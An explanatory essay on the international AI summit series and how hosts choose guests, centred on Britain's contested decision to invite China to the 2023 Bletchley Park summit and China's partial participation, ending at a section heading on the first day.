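# China's Invitation to Bletchley Park and the Politics of Who Attends AI Summits

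## The AI summit series and how its guests are chosen

The AI summit series is a set of international meetings where ministers and heads of government discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and some civil society groups (organisations outside government and business, such as trade unions, rights groups and charities). Britain held the first at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since, and Switzerland plans to hold the fifth in June 2027. The best-known text from the series is the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it on the first day of the first summit.

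The AI summits are not based on a treaty, and they have no members or permanent secretariat to keep records and circulate papers. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this reverses the usual order, in which countries found an organisation that then calls the meetings. The UN climate convention, for example, has a secretariat that organises the annual climate conferences. With AI, the meetings came first, and any institution would have to grow out of them.

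The host sends the invitations and sets the agenda. In a memo advising officials, Velasco and colleagues, a group of thirty authors, argue for continuing the series. Organisers of the earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, which is a good reason to trust its account of procedure, perhaps more than its judgement that the first two summits succeeded.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a structured, recurring process. The summits do now recur, but when Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in July 2026, with two more summits to examine, they still found informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. The summit texts have not become law either. Asia Society's *AI for All* (2026) noted before the New Delhi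 meeting that the meeting, like its predecessors, would probably produce no binding agreement.

| Official name | Dates | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Milton Keynes | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul (leaders met online) | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France |
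| India AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026 | Bharat Mandapam, New Delhi | India |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Palexpo, Geneva | Switzerland |

Each host can change a lot about the summit, including its name, which featured "safety" in 2023, "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026. Countries volunteer to host, without any vote or fixed rotation. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced during the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host in 2027, a month after his government had confirmed the funding, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028.

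Attendance has varied just as widely. Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to the ministers' day at Bletchley. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris, and delegations from over 100 came to New Delhi. Attendance does not vary this way at other bodies that discuss AI, such as the UN and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, because membership determines their core participants. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts how, within about six weeks of 2026, the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the UN convened all 193 of its member states in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An AI summit has no fixed membership, so its host can move fast and fit the guests to the agenda, but can also expect absent governments to suspect favouritism.

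### Levels of admission

A host can invite a guest to a summit but limit its role, for example by letting it speak in the discussions but not negotiate the final text. Velasco and colleagues describe a "level of involvement" that ranges from observing, to speaking in the discussions, to negotiating and endorsing the final text.

The most visible level is the public plenary. At Bletchley the organisers streamed the first day's keynote speeches, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. A place on that stage gives a government standing and publicity, but no influence over what the summit will agree.

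Besides the plenary, the summits hold roundtables, which are smaller discussions without an audience. Each roundtable at Bletchley had a chair. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the one on the misuse of frontier AI, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. "Frontier AI" was the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The limited public record of these talks consists mainly of the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which set out themes and main points. Britain issued the summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they did not represent its own policy.

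The summits also divide guests by rank. At Bletchley, ministers met on the first day. On the second, according to the UK government's programme, the prime minister would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts". On the eve of that session, The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN as expected in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. The leading AI companies would join for a second session. At Seoul, the leaders met first. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists a leaders' session for "a limited number of participants" on 21 May, co-chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak, and a ministers' session on 22 May.

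Diplomats often call the smaller kind of group "like-minded countries", meaning allies and partners with similar political systems and interests. Being like-minded in this sense is in practice a condition of entry.

The last level is signature. Summits end in outcome documents (the declarations, statements and sets of commitments that participants endorse), and the signatories need not match the guest list. On the first day at Bletchley, all the governmental participants, meaning the 28 invited parties and the host, signed the declaration. The number has caused slight confusion in the press. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) refers to 29 countries, which counts the EU as a country. A day later the smaller leaders' group agreed a further statement on safety testing, so the summit produced two texts backed by different sets of governments.

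A government included at one of these levels may not be included at the others. It can sign the main declaration but be missing from the leaders' session, which is how China's part at Bletchley looked from the outside. It can also have a seat at every level but send someone too junior to make commitments on its behalf. Velasco and colleagues mention the uneven rank of delegations as a separate source of friction.

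The UK government capped attendance at around 100 participants to keep the discussion "small and focused", according to its public introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). With so few places, inviting more of one kind of guest meant inviting fewer of another. For people who would not get in, the government ran four official events beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK, and promised to use the results in its planning.

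### The sherpa

Heads of state or government leave these guest lists to a sherpa, the official who prepares a summit as their personal representative. The sherpa sounds out other governments and negotiates the agenda, the texts, and who will attend and in what capacity. The name comes from the guides who take climbers up Himalayan peaks.

In 2023 Britain appointed two Prime Minister's Representatives for its summit at Bletchley Park. Jonathan Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and the G20. Matt Clifford, a less conventional choice, ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The UK government charged them with "rallying leading AI nations, companies and experts", and Bletchley Park wrote that they would "spearhead talks and negotiations".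 Pairing a diplomat with an investor made sense because the summit needed the heads of AI companies about as much as it needed ministers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford the week after the summit.

A sherpa's influence lies in the weeks before a summit. On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced that Black and Clifford were beginning talks with countries and some frontier AI companies. It also set out the five objectives that would frame the discussion, starting with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain had consulted some interested parties by then, but most of the invited governments probably first saw the agenda after it was written. Eight weeks later the declaration came out on the first day of the summit, within hours of the opening speeches, so negotiators must have settled nearly all of its wording before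 the delegations arrived. A country that wanted to change the text had to talk to the sherpas in September and October rather than wait for the summit.

Velasco and colleagues add that a sherpa gains influence from the leader. When a prime minister or president has visibly staked prestige on an event, other governments find it harder to arrive with nothing to offer. This may be why hosts pick well-connected people for the job. Switzerland has given part of this work to Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN for ten years.

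### The setting in 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The wording suggested a gathering of allies. According to the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he would stress the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" working together on an international framework. In it, he also promised that Britain would "stand together with our allies". The release mentions China once, when it ranks Britain third in AI behind the United States and China. Downing Street also spoke of "like-minded countries", according to City AM's *Sunak in DC*. When reporters asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, the prime minister's spokesman said no. No one had announced or ruled out an invitation to Beijing.

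The announcement promised to build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and China belonged to none of them. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a policy body made up mostly of wealthy market democracies. France and Canada launched the Global Partnership in 2018, and the OECD now hosts it. The G7 had started its own talks on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, earlier in 2023, and published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit began. China did belong to the UN and the G20, which were both discussing AI, but neither specialised in the most capable systems.

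Britain's introduction to the summit focused on two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to international work already under way. The forums it named for other AI harms were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process, and China took part in none of them. If Britain wanted to talk to China about frontier AI in a forum made for the purpose, it would have to invite China to Bletchley.

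On 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the opening, the US Department of Commerce tightened its export controls on China. According to Henshall, the new rules updated restrictions from a year earlier and barred the sale and resale to China of chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips. Frontier models need very large numbers of these chips, so the controls restricted a supply central to China's AI industry. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and the market economy.

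The controls were part of a wider American effort to keep advanced AI from rivals and coordinate with a small group of allies through forums like the G7. A summit that seated China beside the United States conflicted with that effort, or at best ran alongside it. The experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about how much room this left for cooperation. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China" and that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley was missing the larger picture. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubted that AI governance could rely on export restrictions for long, and thought further summits might usefully complement the G7 and direct talks between the two powers. Both described a difficulty for the host, since the two guests whose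 agreement mattered most were in open dispute over the technology on the agenda.

### The choices a host faces

A summit host first decides whether to invite a rival, because that decision affects who else will attend and how freely they will talk. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park over objections from its own MPs and from allies, arguing that a serious discussion needed all the leading AI powers. A host that invites a rival must then decide whether to include it on the stage, in the roundtables, at the leaders' table and in the signing of each text. Only precedent carries over to the next summit, so each new host can decide differently, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each had to deal with China afresh.

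After deciding whether to invite a rival, the host chooses among other governments. Only a handful of countries have companies at the frontier of AI, so the host needs a reason besides capability to invite, say, Kenya or Chile but not their neighbours. This question is most pressing for the Global South, a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. Companies and civil society groups fill the remaining places, and the host weighs people who can change how a model is built against people who can speak for those it may harm.

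A host makes all these choices hoping that the summit will produce a text, but it is hard to say how far the guests determine which dangers the text includes. The host's own agenda and the politics of Washington and Beijing might have led to much the same wording with a different guest list. Hosts could continue to decide case by case, or they could bind themselves to written criteria for admission, as Velasco and colleagues urge, but they would then give up the freedom that let Britain invite China.

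## Britain's decision to invite China, and the objections to it

Rishi Sunak described the summit as a gathering of allies when he announced it on 7 June 2023. On 19 September his foreign secretary confirmed that Britain had invited China. Five weeks later a minister said that China had accepted, but the government still would not promise that a delegation would come. Anu Bradford (2023), a law professor who studies technology regulation, had written in September that the biggest decision facing British officials was whether to invite China or host a more exclusive gathering of democracies.

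### June to September 2023

For most of the summer, the government left open whether it would invite China. On 10 August it named Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford as its negotiators, but the summit still had no settled date or guest list. The law firm Akin Gump listed China's admission among the open questions in a briefing that day, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023).

Japan was already objecting in private, according to the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Citing Japanese and British government sources, it reported that Britain was keen to invite China and that Tokyo had told London it would not support this. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, relayed the story in August. Japan reportedly thought it too early to bring China into top-level talks before the G7 had reached some agreement. Nikkei also mentioned alternatives to a summit that included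 China, including one for G7 leaders only.

Japan had a stake in that order of events because the G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima AI Process in Japan in May, and the Japanese government hoped to lead it. So the objection was partly about timing, and it was partly met when the G7 released its code of conduct just before the Bletchley summit opened.

The American and European reservations are harder to establish. Air Street Press, the blog of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote around the start of September that China would probably attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, over the objections of the United States, the EU and Japan. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, also attributed the limits on China's participation to Washington. Air Street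 wanted China kept out and China Daily wanted it fully included, so they had no common interest in inventing an American objection, but both were relaying press reports, and neither named an official or gave Washington's reasons. Five weeks after Britain confirmed its invitation to China, the White House announced that Vice-President Kamala Harris would attend, so whatever the Americans had said in private, they did not make their own attendance depend on China's exclusion.

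Meanwhile Britain was repairing relations with China. On 30 August James Cleverly became the first foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years, and he said that isolating China would be a mistake. On 10 September Sunak met the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in New Delhi. By then the British press was widely reporting the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, and Sunak protested to Li about Chinese interference in British democracy.

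Cleverly confirmed the invitation nine days later. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations ...". Reporters then asked Downing Street whether China now counted as "like-minded", the phrase the government had used in June. According to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023), the prime minister's spokesman called China "an authoritarian country" and a significant challenge, with which Britain should engage only when that served the British public. The government had dropped like-mindedness as a condition for the summit as a whole, rather than counting China as like-minded, and kept the condition for some of the sessions.

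Downing Street would not say whether the invitation was addressed to President Xi Jinping, and left Beijing to choose its representative. Black and Clifford were still working out with China and other governments how each would take part.

### The workshop case for inviting China

The fullest early argument for inviting China came out of a small expert workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held soon after the June announcement. The government had no part in it, and the participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it. Garfinkel and Heim drew on the discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* but did not claim to record a consensus.

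Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks on governing AI. The OECD, the G7 and any meeting the United States called would exclude China by default. The UN would include it, but might struggle to make progress because of its structure. These participants expected global governance of AI to fail eventually without China, because unsafe development in one major AI power could threaten everyone else. They did not think export controls on chips removed the problem, since controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

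They also argued for inviting China to the first summit rather than a later one, because a government is more likely to adopt a framework it feels it helped create than one that others drafted before it arrived. Chinese policy on advanced AI also had some "plasticity" in 2023, which Garfinkel and Heim expected to fade as Beijing wrote its own regulations and made public statements. Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher on China and the only participant to waive anonymity, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. There was some sign that people in China would be receptive, because a number of prominent Chinese academics had signed that year's one-sentence public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

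One participant opposed inviting China at all, arguing that the summit would get less done. Garfinkel and Heim noted that other governments and non-governmental guests might be less keen to come, that there would be more disagreement, and that people would explore some subjects less freely with Chinese officials listening. Smaller side meetings would help with some of these problems, and the organisers could ask other likely guests how serious the rest were.

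The point about venues was factually correct. "Only opportunity" was too strong, given the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, but that was nearly three years away. The point about plasticity was a forecast, and events in the autumn fit it rather well. By September, according to RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, China had become the first country to regulate generative AI. On 18 October, two weeks before Bletchley, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. Either the window was closing, as the workshop had feared, or it had mostly closed before Britain invited China.

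The British timetable undercut the co-creation argument. Britain published the summit's objectives two weeks before it confirmed China's invitation. Unless Black and Clifford had privately consulted Beijing before then, China could help word a statement about frontier AI but had no say in choosing the subject. This was a more limited form of co-creation than the one envisaged at the workshop, though most of the other guests were in the same position.

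There is little sign that China's presence put off other guests, as some had feared, though attendance is only a rough guide. Harris came, as did the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Japan was due to join the leaders' session by video despite its objection. President Biden and President Macron stayed away, which the British press treated as a snub, but the reports of their absence did not connect it with China. Nobody outside the room can measure whether participants spoke less candidly because China was there.

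### Exclusion, the sidelines, one day or full attendance

Leaving China out was the simpler option. It matched what Sunak had announced in June, suited Japan, and would have let allies speak freely. Air Street Press also argued that the democracies had not yet settled what they wanted to govern. Some experts wanted to prevent catastrophes, others to set common standards for fair use or to widen access to the technology, and each aim called for a different kind of institution. Air Street Press thought it reckless to invite "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" before a forum of like-minded nations had resolved these differences.

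Such forums already existed, so a summit of allies would have been a fourth or fifth meeting of much the same people. Huw Roberts, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views compiled by Pia Hüsch, that like-minded countries were making progress in those forums without China. He thought frontier AI was the subject on which they needed China. The summit's organisers often used the example of an AI system that makes it easier to find information useful for a biological attack. If every country but China agreed to block this, someone who wanted the information could turn to a Chinese system.

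The plan to keep China on the sidelines looks like a compromise between departments, or between Britain and its allies, and hardly anyone seems to have argued for it on its merits. It would have let ministers tell one audience that China was there and another that it was not really taking part. It also left unclear whether a Chinese official could comment on a draft. China Daily called it "ludicrous" that a delegation from a leading AI power should wait outside for others to decide.

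The Guardian reported in September that Sunak was considering admitting China for only one day, in part because of concern about spying, and the *Global Times* quoted the report in October. By 26 October, Forrest and Devlin (2023) were describing the plan as settled in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. Chinese officials would join the first day's discussions, and the second day would be for like-minded countries. The GovAI workshop had suggested a similar arrangement, with a wide meeting to agree on the risks and a smaller one where allies could be frank. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the plan on the opening day, telling Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters quoted his remark in a story that Kontan republished as *China Took Part in Leaders'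 AI Meeting*, which also reported that China had joined the second day's meeting after all.

The government's own reasoning most directly supported full attendance. If no agreement on frontier AI could work without China, it made little sense to send China home before the leaders met. Roberts warned the organisers against leaving China "largely sidelined", and China Daily demanded that it come as a full participant. The arguments against full attendance were the loss of candour, the objections from allies, and opposition within the Conservative Party, where one former leader and one former prime minister wanted China excluded altogether.

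Inviting China for one day was the least demanding option for everyone. It also broadly fit British policy at the time, since the government believed its own argument about shared risks but did not quite trust China. The Integrated Review Refresh, the government's statement of foreign and security policy from earlier that year, called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but left room for constructive relations. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) concluded that the invitation only appeared to contradict that policy. Sunak called the invitation "very consistent" with his foreign policy.

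### Espionage and the arrested researcher

The spying case gave opponents of the invitation an opportunity to press their objections. On 11 September Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, gave the interview published as Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023). The interviewer first asked why the case worried him so much.

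Police had arrested Christopher Cash, the researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, in March 2023, three months before Sunak announced the summit, but the public learned of the arrests only in September. China Daily wrote as if the arrest had happened on the eve of Sunak's meeting with Li, and said this was probably no coincidence. That suspicion could at most apply to when the arrests became public. Cash insisted he was innocent, and Beijing called the allegations "malicious slander".

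Prosecutors charged both men in April 2024 under the Official Secrets Act of 1911, alleging that they had gathered and passed on information prejudicial to the state between December 2021 and February 2023. In September 2025, about three weeks before the trial was due to begin, the prosecution told the court it would offer no evidence, and the judge entered verdicts of not guilty. BBC's *Charges dropped against two men accused of spying for China* reports that the Crown Prosecution Service had decided its evidence did not meet the threshold for a trial. The Home Office and Downing Street said they were disappointed. Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP to whom Cash had reportedly had access, told the Commons that the evidence showed a clear line from the two men to the top of the Chinese Communist Party.

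Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy looked into why the case had collapsed. After a Court of Appeal ruling, the Crown Prosecution Service believed it had to prove that China had been an "active threat" to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Its main witness, a deputy national security adviser, would not use those words because he had agreed to give evidence only in line with the government policy of the day. The committee was surprised that prosecutors thought the evidence too weak to put before a jury (*Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, which includes the official replies). It found no deliberate effort to obstruct the case, though according to its press notice, reproduced as Wired-Gov's *China spy case* (2025), it thought parts of the process "shambolic".

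The case collapsed before a jury heard the evidence, so it did not establish whether China ran a spy in Parliament. It has limited bearing on the 2023 decision to invite China, because the allegation concerned information about Parliament and nobody suggested that either man had sought AI secrets. Even a conviction would not have shown what a Chinese vice-minister could learn at Bletchley that he could not read in the chairs' published summaries.

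People who worried about Chinese espionage had better evidence than the Cash case. Chatham House noted that Britain and its allies had attributed the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, to hackers backed by the Chinese state, and that in 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together in public for the first time to warn about China. This evidence of intent and skill supported keeping Chinese officials out of conversations about how allies test models or defend networks, but it was a much weaker reason to exclude them from a discussion of whether AI might help someone make a weapon.

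Bob Seely, a Conservative MP on the Foreign Affairs Committee who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, made a milder version of the same point to Forrest and Devlin. He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". He still thought the invitation "broadly good news", because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons Defence Committee, had also argued for inviting China, by analogy with the international regulation of nuclear power. Conservative critics of Beijing therefore disagreed about the invitation.

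The government had a chance to answer the security objection in detail. On 19 September, the day of Cleverly's announcement, an MP asked the science department in a written question what assessment it had made of the effect on national security of inviting China. The department replied on 17 October (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). It repeated Cleverly's sentence about keeping the public safe almost word for word, described Britain's approach as protecting its institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where this was in the national interest, and said it had judged an invitation to be in that interest. The reply gives a reason for inviting China but does not describe an assessment or show whether officials had made one.

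In the week of the summit, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, distinguished safety, which Britain had to discuss with China, from innovation, which it "would not want to share with anybody but our allies" (City A.M., *UK minister*). He argued that China could not have one method of making AI safe while everyone else had another.

This distinction helps officials decide roughly what to put on each day's agenda, and it addresses the worry that China would come to collect technology. In practice it is less clear than Camrose made it sound. Testing whether a model can help with a cyber attack means finding out how good it is at cyber attacks, and the result is useful to an attacker too. This hardly matters at a ministers' roundtable, but it would matter a great deal in a meeting about the methods and results of safety tests, and safety testing was on the agenda for the second day.

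### Whether China would keep its word

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him on 26 October, six days before the summit, and posted the letter on X. She said she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to reconsider it. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss made three claims in it, some stronger than others.

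She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and that it regarded AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Good evidence supported the charge of oppression. Air Street Press cited the use of AI in the repression of the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and quoted Chinese rules that required AI-generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned content that might subvert state power. It also quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who considered information control the overriding goal of China's early rules on algorithms.

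Supporters of the invitation thought Britain could learn from the same regulations. Roberts had argued in a letter to the Financial Times that China was ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI, and that the summit would benefit from its experience. Both readings can be true, since a rule that holds companies responsible for what their models produce can serve both censorship and safety. China's record of repression is relevant to whether Britain should admire its regulations, but it doesn't show whether Beijing wants to prevent its own models from helping terrorists. An authoritarian government has no obvious reason to be relaxed about that risk.

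Truss also compared the invitation with the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Dowden had taken that decision as digital secretary, and Truss thought it should have guided the choice of guests. This was awkward for Dowden, who had been on the radio that morning talking about China's acceptance. But the comparison is weak, because Huawei's equipment would have sat inside the national telephone network for years. A delegation visiting a country house for a day hears only what people choose to say in front of it, and the host can keep it out of some discussions.

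Her remaining claim was that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Some weeks earlier, Air Street Press had set out a record that supported this prediction. The firm wrote that China was still in breach of promises to open its markets that it had made on joining the World Trade Organisation in 2001. It said China had also tried to move decisions on internet standards from bodies where companies and engineers have a voice to the International Telecommunication Union, where only states can negotiate. There, according to the firm, China had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed. The firm added that Huawei, with Chinese support, had promoted a new internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic.

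An investor's blog is not a neutral source, and China would dispute much of its account. Even if the account is accurate, the trade example concerns breaking a binding commitment, and the summit was not going to produce one. It is hard to say what would count as breaking the Bletchley Declaration, so Truss's prediction was a weaker objection than it sounded.

But the same fact damages the government's case. Cleverly and the science department both said that Britain could not keep its public safe without China at the summit. A declaration too weak for China to break could not directly protect anyone. The more accurate argument was that talking might lead to a stronger agreement later, but that was as much a prediction as Truss's.

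The telecommunications examples raise a different worry, that a state may join a body in order to change what it does. This worry applies even if nothing is binding. Garfinkel and Heim counted it as a benefit that China might come to see itself as a co-creator of the rules. Air Street Press feared this because it expected China to push the rules in an authoritarian direction. Both sides agreed that early admission brings influence over the text, but they disagreed about how China would use it. A host can test this, unlike sincerity, by looking at which changes a government requests to the draft.

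Sunak answered objections to the invitation in advance, in a speech on the morning of 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. "And yes – we’ve invited China," he said, acknowledging that some people wanted it excluded. He argued that there could be no serious strategy for AI "without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China had been the right thing to do, though perhaps not the easy one (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023).

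The phrase "at least trying" committed Sunak to the view that Britain should make the attempt, but left open whether China would co-operate or comply. That made the sentence hard to refute, but it did not really answer Truss, who thought the attempt itself a mistake. Downing Street responded to her letter by saying that its position had not changed.

In the same speech Sunak proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, with members nominated by the countries and organisations that attended. Attending would therefore give China a say in who wrote the scientific account of the risks, and that influence might last longer than the summit's discussions. Chatham House thought Britain was likely to want China on such a panel, and that Chinese membership would set it apart from existing transatlantic and European initiatives. The critics focused on the summit and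 said little about the panel, though a government trying to steer the outcome might have gained more from the panel.

Duncan Smith objected instead to how the invitation would look. He called it "astonishing", said that the government's stance smelled "of appeasement", and argued that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". On 31 October, the eve of the summit, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* ran an article headlined *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). To that extent he was right that Beijing would take the invitation as a tribute. But when China Daily accused Sunak of lacking backbone, it was for limiting China's participation in the summit, which the paper took as a sign that he was giving way to Washington and to his own backbenchers.

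### Beijing's complaint and its late acceptance

Chinese commentary before the summit kept to two themes that pulled against each other. Britain needed China, and Britain was treating China badly.

Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies had taken a friendlier view in August, telling the *Global Times* that Britain understood it could not establish broad international rules on AI without China. He said a Chinese delegation would also let Britain and others learn how China was developing and regulating the technology, and attributed Japan's resistance to its wish to be the only Asian country in the discussion. In mid-October, the newspaper's *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* (2023) described the invitation as a possible sign that British policy was becoming "rational and pragmatic", then moved quickly to trade.

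Chinese commentators objected more sharply to partial admission. *China Daily* argued in its editorial of 18 September that a summit which kept China from meaningful involvement would simply help Washington impose its own rules. At that point China was still most likely to be offered a place on the sidelines, and Cleverly did not confirm the invitation until the next day. In the *Global Times* article of 31 October, Qin An, a Chinese specialist in cyber security, said that the so-called like-minded countries were following the United States in forming a "small circle" without China.

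The complaint had some merit. China signed the declaration on Wednesday but was not expected at Thursday's leaders' meeting, so it had reason to think that the real business would take place without it. But the complaint also overrated that meeting, since China's influence over the declaration depended on its earlier contacts with Black and Clifford. Attending would have given China more standing and a say in the separate statement on safety testing.

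Beijing was slow to accept the invitation. The United States issued its new chip controls on 17 October, the same day the science department defended the invitation in Parliament. The next day, Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a passage against technological barriers and unilateral coercive measures. That same day the Financial Times, citing British and Chinese officials, reported that China was expected at Bletchley but had not confirmed. It gave the chip controls and the hostility of some British and European politicians as reasons to doubt that China would attend.

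Dowden announced on BBC radio on the morning of 26 October that China had accepted the invitation. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quotes him as saying that he expected the Chinese to come but would wait to see "who actually turns up". That afternoon Sunak also told reporters that he could not be completely certain China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). Four days later Chatham House still thought that China was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

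Sunak had by then put himself in a weak position. He had told the country that no serious strategy on AI was possible without trying to engage China, and several G7 leaders were not coming. If the Chinese delegation had also stayed away, the summit would have fallen short by his own standard. Shen Yi, who directs research on cyberspace at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the *Global Times* that without China the event would suffer a huge blow and might lose all its significance. Sunak's public case for inviting China gave Beijing leverage, and it put off confirming its attendance for as long as it could. On 31 October, The National (2023) reported that the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui was expected to arrive with foreign ministry officials and people from Chinese companies and universities. That evening, the *Global Times* reported that China had still not released any names.

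## What China took part in at Bletchley Park

China took part publicly in the first day of the Bletchley Park summit but not the second. On Wednesday 1 November 2023, its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke from the main stage, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. On Thursday, ten countries and the European Union agreed a plan for testing AI models. China did not join them, and Wu did not appear at any of the public events. On Friday, his ministry said he had attended on Thursday, and the British government would not discuss it.

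### The sherpas in Beijing

Matt Clifford described Britain's talks with China some months later in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He worked on the summit for ten weeks, plus a two-week handover, and in that time went to Beijing with others from the summit team. They had expected resistance because of the tension between China and the West over technology, but Clifford said it was more like "pushing on an open door", as both officials and companies wanted to talk.

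At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, Clifford's hosts gave a presentation on risk that covered AI systems copying themselves without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He was struck by how familiar the subject matter was, since he could have read much the same list on a Western AI safety forum. He did not know how far one list had come from the other, but the overlap meant the two sides began with a similar framework.

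Other evidence from that autumn supports the same conclusion. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, which attended the summit, describes a meeting at Ditchley Park in England where Chinese and Western scientists agreed that future AI systems might escape human control altogether. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative also called for AI to remain under human control. Bill Drexel, the think-tank researcher, was more cautious. When several prominent Chinese academics co-signed a paper on extreme risks in late October, he told Henshall that they might have cleared it with officials first. That could mean Beijing shared the concern, or that it saw joining the discussion as a way to gain time for its own AI industry.

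Clifford said that Britain had planned the summit in two layers. The global layer included China, and the British expected it to be thin. The Western layer was "quite thick and getting thicker". He thought the thin layer was worth having because it started a dialogue, and that the timing had been lucky. In the autumn of 2023, the American export controls seemed to be working and China felt that it was behind. A few months later, Huawei's chips had improved, Chinese confidence had returned, and Clifford doubted that Britain could still have obtained even the declaration. Drexel, who had no part in the negotiations, similarly thought that if China's leaders believed they could not keep pace, they might favour strict international safety measures that would slow American developers.

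This is hard to reconcile with press reports that the new American chip controls of 17 October might keep China away. Both accounts may be right. Chinese officials may have wanted to talk because China was falling behind, but found it embarrassing to do so publicly just after the new controls. That would explain a warm reception in Beijing followed by a very late acceptance.

Clifford was describing his own success, and he did not say which changes Beijing wanted in the draft, what Britain offered in return, or which parts of the work Black did. Going by his account, the sherpas won China's signature mainly by going in person and asking for little. Clifford thought his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was fair to suggest that Bletchley had been an easy case, since governments find it much easier to agree that a new technology is important than to set limits on it.

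### Wednesday: the stage, the roundtables and the declaration

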